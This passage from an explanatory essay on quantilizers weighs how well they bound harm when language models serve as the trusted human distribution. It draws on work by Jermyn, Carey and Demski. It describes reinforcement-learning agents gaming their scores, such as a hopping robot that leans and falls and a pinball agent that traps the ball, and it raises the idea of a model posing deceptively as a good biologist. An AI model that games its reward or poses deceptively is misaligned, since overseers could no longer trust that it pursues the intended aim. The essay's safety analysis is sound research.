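The other requirement is that harm adds up step by step, and that each step is safe enough whatever came before. A figure of one in a million for a whole attempt doesn't establish this. Suppose the discovery is itself the disaster, such as a way to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. The weaker model reaches it about once in a million attempts, so its expected harm per attempt is within one in a million. But a system that checks every step and completes all ten causes the disaster every time. The assumption fails at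 the last step, because after nine correct steps the weaker model has a 25% chance of causing the disaster on the tenth.

There is little evidence about how safely people behave in situations they rarely reach. A researcher gets nine steps in a row right once in 512 attempts, and the weaker model does so once in 262,144.

According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A reply to *Explained simply quantilizers*, a short introduction to quantilizers, gives the example of quantilizing each day of trading on the stock market, where correlations between the days can multiply the harm. The same thing happens with the ten steps, where choosing each with a *q* of one quarter can make a particular sequence 4<sup>10</sup> times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Without the assumption that harm adds up, the only bound left is the earlier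 one, which guaranteed nothing.

### Language models as the trusted distribution

LessWrong's summary page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design somebody could build. One obstacle was that nobody could write down the probability of every action a person might take. A language model offers a way round this because it has learned such a distribution from text, at least for actions that people describe.

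Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (July 2022) describes how this would work. The developer prompts a model trained on human text with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task. The model, writing as that person, then writes 1/*q* descriptions of how to do the task, and the system returns the one with the best score.

This simple version has the same bound. An action can be picked from *N* samples only if at least one contains it, and the chance of that is at most *N* times the action's probability under γ. Picking the best of 1,024 therefore makes no action more than 1,024 times as likely. This is slightly less effective than the exact quantilizer, because 1,024 samples that each have a one in 1,024 chance of success include a success only 63% of the time. In mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, Yue and colleagues'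 experiments suggest that a few hundred samples from a pretrained model often contain an answer that passes.

Jermyn was sceptical. If the system samples once, it is about as safe as a person and no more capable. If it samples many times, it finds more powerful answers, but they are less like anything in the distribution he trusts. The model might write as a biologist more capable than any who exists, or as a deceptive AI that pretends to be a good and capable biologist. He also thought the method used computing poorly, because picking the best of 1,024 samples takes 1,024 times as much as producing a single answer. He expected developers to do better by training a bigger model for longer.

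He could not follow the part of Taylor's paper on what she called targeted impact and asked for corrections. MIRI describes targeted impact as specifying a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has low impact, without requiring low impact overall.

The ten-step example supports the main part of Jermyn's conclusion. When *k*/*p* fixes the harm per success, a quantilizer that succeeds more often also has a proportionately higher bound on harm. But *k* and *p* depend on the model. Jermyn treats a system as gaining power by moving further from the human distribution. A model that had learned more of what scientists actually do would start with a higher *p*, so it could be more useful without moving as far.

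One reply to Jermyn objected that he had made the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems trained to maximise a score when the training distribution really is safe and a light selection is enough. The reply also suggested training a second model on the selected answers. That would reduce the compute needed for each answer, but the second model would at best copy the selected distribution, so the factor of 1/*q* would remain.

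Another reply suggested feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that its standard for pretty good biology research would slowly rise. Jermyn wasn't reassured, since a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous system. The bound also weakens with each round of retraining. If developers keep the best tenth of outputs in each of three rounds, an output can become up to 1,000 times as likely as it was in the original human distribution.

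Prompting for ability has a similar cost. Jermyn considers asking for an extremely capable person instead of a merely good one, which gives better answers and raises the odds of bad ones. For a model that conditions perfectly on an event *E*, such as the writer being extremely capable, the definition of conditional probability gives

$$P(a\mid E)=\frac{P(a,E)}{P(E)}\;\le\;\frac{P(a)}{P(E)}$$

This has the same form as the quantilizer's bound, with the rarity of the prompt in place of *q*. If one in a thousand passages matches the prompt, an action can become up to 1,000 times as likely as it was across all the text. Asking for a page from a laboratory notebook may bring out the process that papers omit, as the weak form of the claim predicts. But it also reduces the safety margin, unless developers have reason to trust notebooks in particular.

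### Is the human prior safe to imitate?

A quantilizer's bound on harm is a multiple of the harm in the trusted distribution, so that harm has to be small. The reply that defended quantilizers treated this as more important than the statistics of selection. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that models have trained on a great deal of fiction, which skews their picture of what people would do. Jermyn worried that the prompt might produce someone who thinks he is good but isn't.

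Missing know-how may raise the harm as well. Experienced scientists avoid many accidents through habits they don't write down, for the same reasons they don't write down how fast to stir. If a model writes a procedure in the style of a paper and a robot carries it out, those precautions could be missing. The gap would then both raise *k* and lower *p*. If *k* were ten times higher, the bound for the weaker model with every step checked would rise from 4 to 40 in a million. Nobody has measured this effect, and protocols written for beginners do include many precautions, so the real factor could be much smaller.

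According to Carey's 2019 post, the guarantee is useful only if the human teacher puts all the important information into either the score or the demonstrations. A teacher who forgets to mention a kind of failure in the score, for example, should still avoid that failure when demonstrating the task. This is a reasonable requirement when the demonstrations show scientists at work, but when they are papers, a precaution can be missing from both the score and the demonstrations.

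Quantilizers did fairly well in an experiment where the demonstrations were complete. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, used recordings of people playing three computer games and gave the programs scores that only partly matched what he wanted. In one game, a simulated one-legged robot is supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward, and reinforcement learning taught it to lean and fall over. In a pinball game, reinforcement learning found a way to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which Carey chose to count as cheating.

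Reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three games, and the quantilizers did better on the true aim each time. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but imitation did somewhat better in the other two. Carey's theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, which was not the game where the quantilizer did best. The experiments were small, and they used records of every move, which nobody could reconstruct for a scientist from her publications.

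Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on what the hidden effects could be. If there is no limit to how good or how bad they could be, a quantilizer with *q* below 1 has no guarantee, and only imitation keeps one. He thinks this may be true of fully general, autonomous tasks, whose consequences could spread very widely. A quantilizer seems better suited to a narrow task where being a modest factor better than a person is enough.

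### Using models as plain language models

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of intelligent agents, would keep models close to human text in a different way. In *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, he argues that a pretrained model is the best statistical model ever built, and that developers spoil it by training it further into an assistant. For example, if someone asks a chatbot for plausible news from 2030, the answer could reflect real trends, science fiction, or a style that raters liked. He considers reinforcement learning inherently more dangerous and wants to show that models can be made more capable in other ways.

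He mainly proposes labelling the training documents with their date, author, type and topic, and training the model to answer queries about them. A user could then set those labels to request a news article dated 2030. He would also train the model to be consistent. If it describes somebody's style, the person's real texts should become more probable given that description, and translating a text into another language and back should preserve its meaning. He compares the result to a microscope that a user points at the training data.

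Labels could help with the gap where the process is in the training text but hard to elicit. A label for notebooks, or for failed attempts, would let a user ask for them directly instead of hoping that the prompt brings them up. Demski warns that if most documents with an author label are academic papers, setting the author may also make the model write academically. Notebooks have a similar problem, since those that survive in public come disproportionately from famous scientists.

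Neither a microscope nor a consistency check helps recover process that was never written down. Suppose developers trained a model to write the notebook behind a paper, and to write the paper that follows from a notebook. The tidy false story of graphene's discovery would pass the consistency check because it leads naturally to the 2004 paper. One reply to Demski gives a simpler case of the same difficulty. A model can work out the day of the week and the phase of the moon from a date, but nobody can recover the date from those two facts.

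Another reply supports the idea that pretrained models hold more knowledge than they readily show. It describes an experiment in which researchers had a pretrained model answer benchmark questions and, where it was least certain, replaced its tokens with ones from a model that had been trained further. Changing fewer than 10% of the tokens made the pretrained model do about as well as the other, and the replacements tended to be linking phrases rather than the substance of the answer. Because benchmarks mostly test things people have written down, this is evidence about elicitation but only weak evidence about hands-on lab skill.

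Demski makes modest claims for the safety of his approach. He says he is ignoring several serious risks, that nobody knows in detail how these models generalise, and that deciding which requests to refuse remains hard. He offers no equivalent of the quantilizer's bound. He suggests a useful test, which is to condition a plain model on an author with good aims and compare its abilities and behaviour with those of agents trained by reinforcement learning.

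### Three ways to respond

Developers who want discoveries from a model that lacks know-how can give it more records, check its work more often, or let it learn by trial and error. These options affect the safety argument very differently.

| Response | Effect on the trusted distribution | Bound in the ten-step example | What the argument then depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add process records | Each step is more likely to be right | From no guarantee to 0.001, if the records bring the model up to the researcher's level | Records as safe to imitate as the rest |
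| Check each step | None | Four in a million | Reliable checks, and harm that adds up |
| Accept reinforcement learning | Training moves the model away from it | None | The score, testing and supervision |

Adding records improves the numbers without changing the argument. Even partial success helps, because raising each step from 25% to 40% takes the bound from useless to about one in a hundred. But the new records become part of what the system imitates. Many of the easiest to obtain come from AI agents or contain reasoning that another model made up, and a distribution that includes them is no longer purely human. Records of how to do difficult experiments also make harmful experiments easier to complete, which raises *k*, though films of accidents and near misses might lower it.

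Checking each step works even if the model learns nothing new, and in the example it improves the bound far more than any gain in know-how does. But it is least suited to the fields with the poorest records, because bench work gives slow and ambiguous answers. A laboratory could still check part of a project. If the weaker model's steps can be checked one at a time except for a run of three, the system needs a *q* of 1/64 for that run, and the total is about 22 in a million.

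Reinforcement learning can supply skills that neither people nor checks provide, and it removes the bound. Developers often add a penalty that discourages the model from drifting away from its pretrained version, which looks like a substitute. The penalty usually limits an average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\gamma)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\gamma(a)}$$

Here π(*a*) is the probability that the trained model gives an action. A quantilizer with *q* of one quarter has a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.39. If a disastrous action has a trusted probability of one in a million, the quantilizer can raise that to at most four in a million. A trained model with the same divergence could take the action about 13% of the time, because a large increase in the probability of one very rare action barely affects the average. Whether it would do so depends on whether the score rewards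 the action, which nobody was sure of. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that reinforcement learning with this kind of limit is also optimal in a sense of its own, but not one that protects against an unknown harm in the worst case.

Developers can combine the responses by keeping trial and error for the steps that need it. Where the model matches the researcher on nine steps and fails at the tenth, they could train a separate system for the tenth step alone, in a setting where its mistakes do little damage, and quantilize the other nine. If all nine are checked, the bound for them is about two in a million. The trained step has no such bound, so developers would have to show by testing that it is safe, but testing one step is a much smaller job than testing a system that does the whole project.
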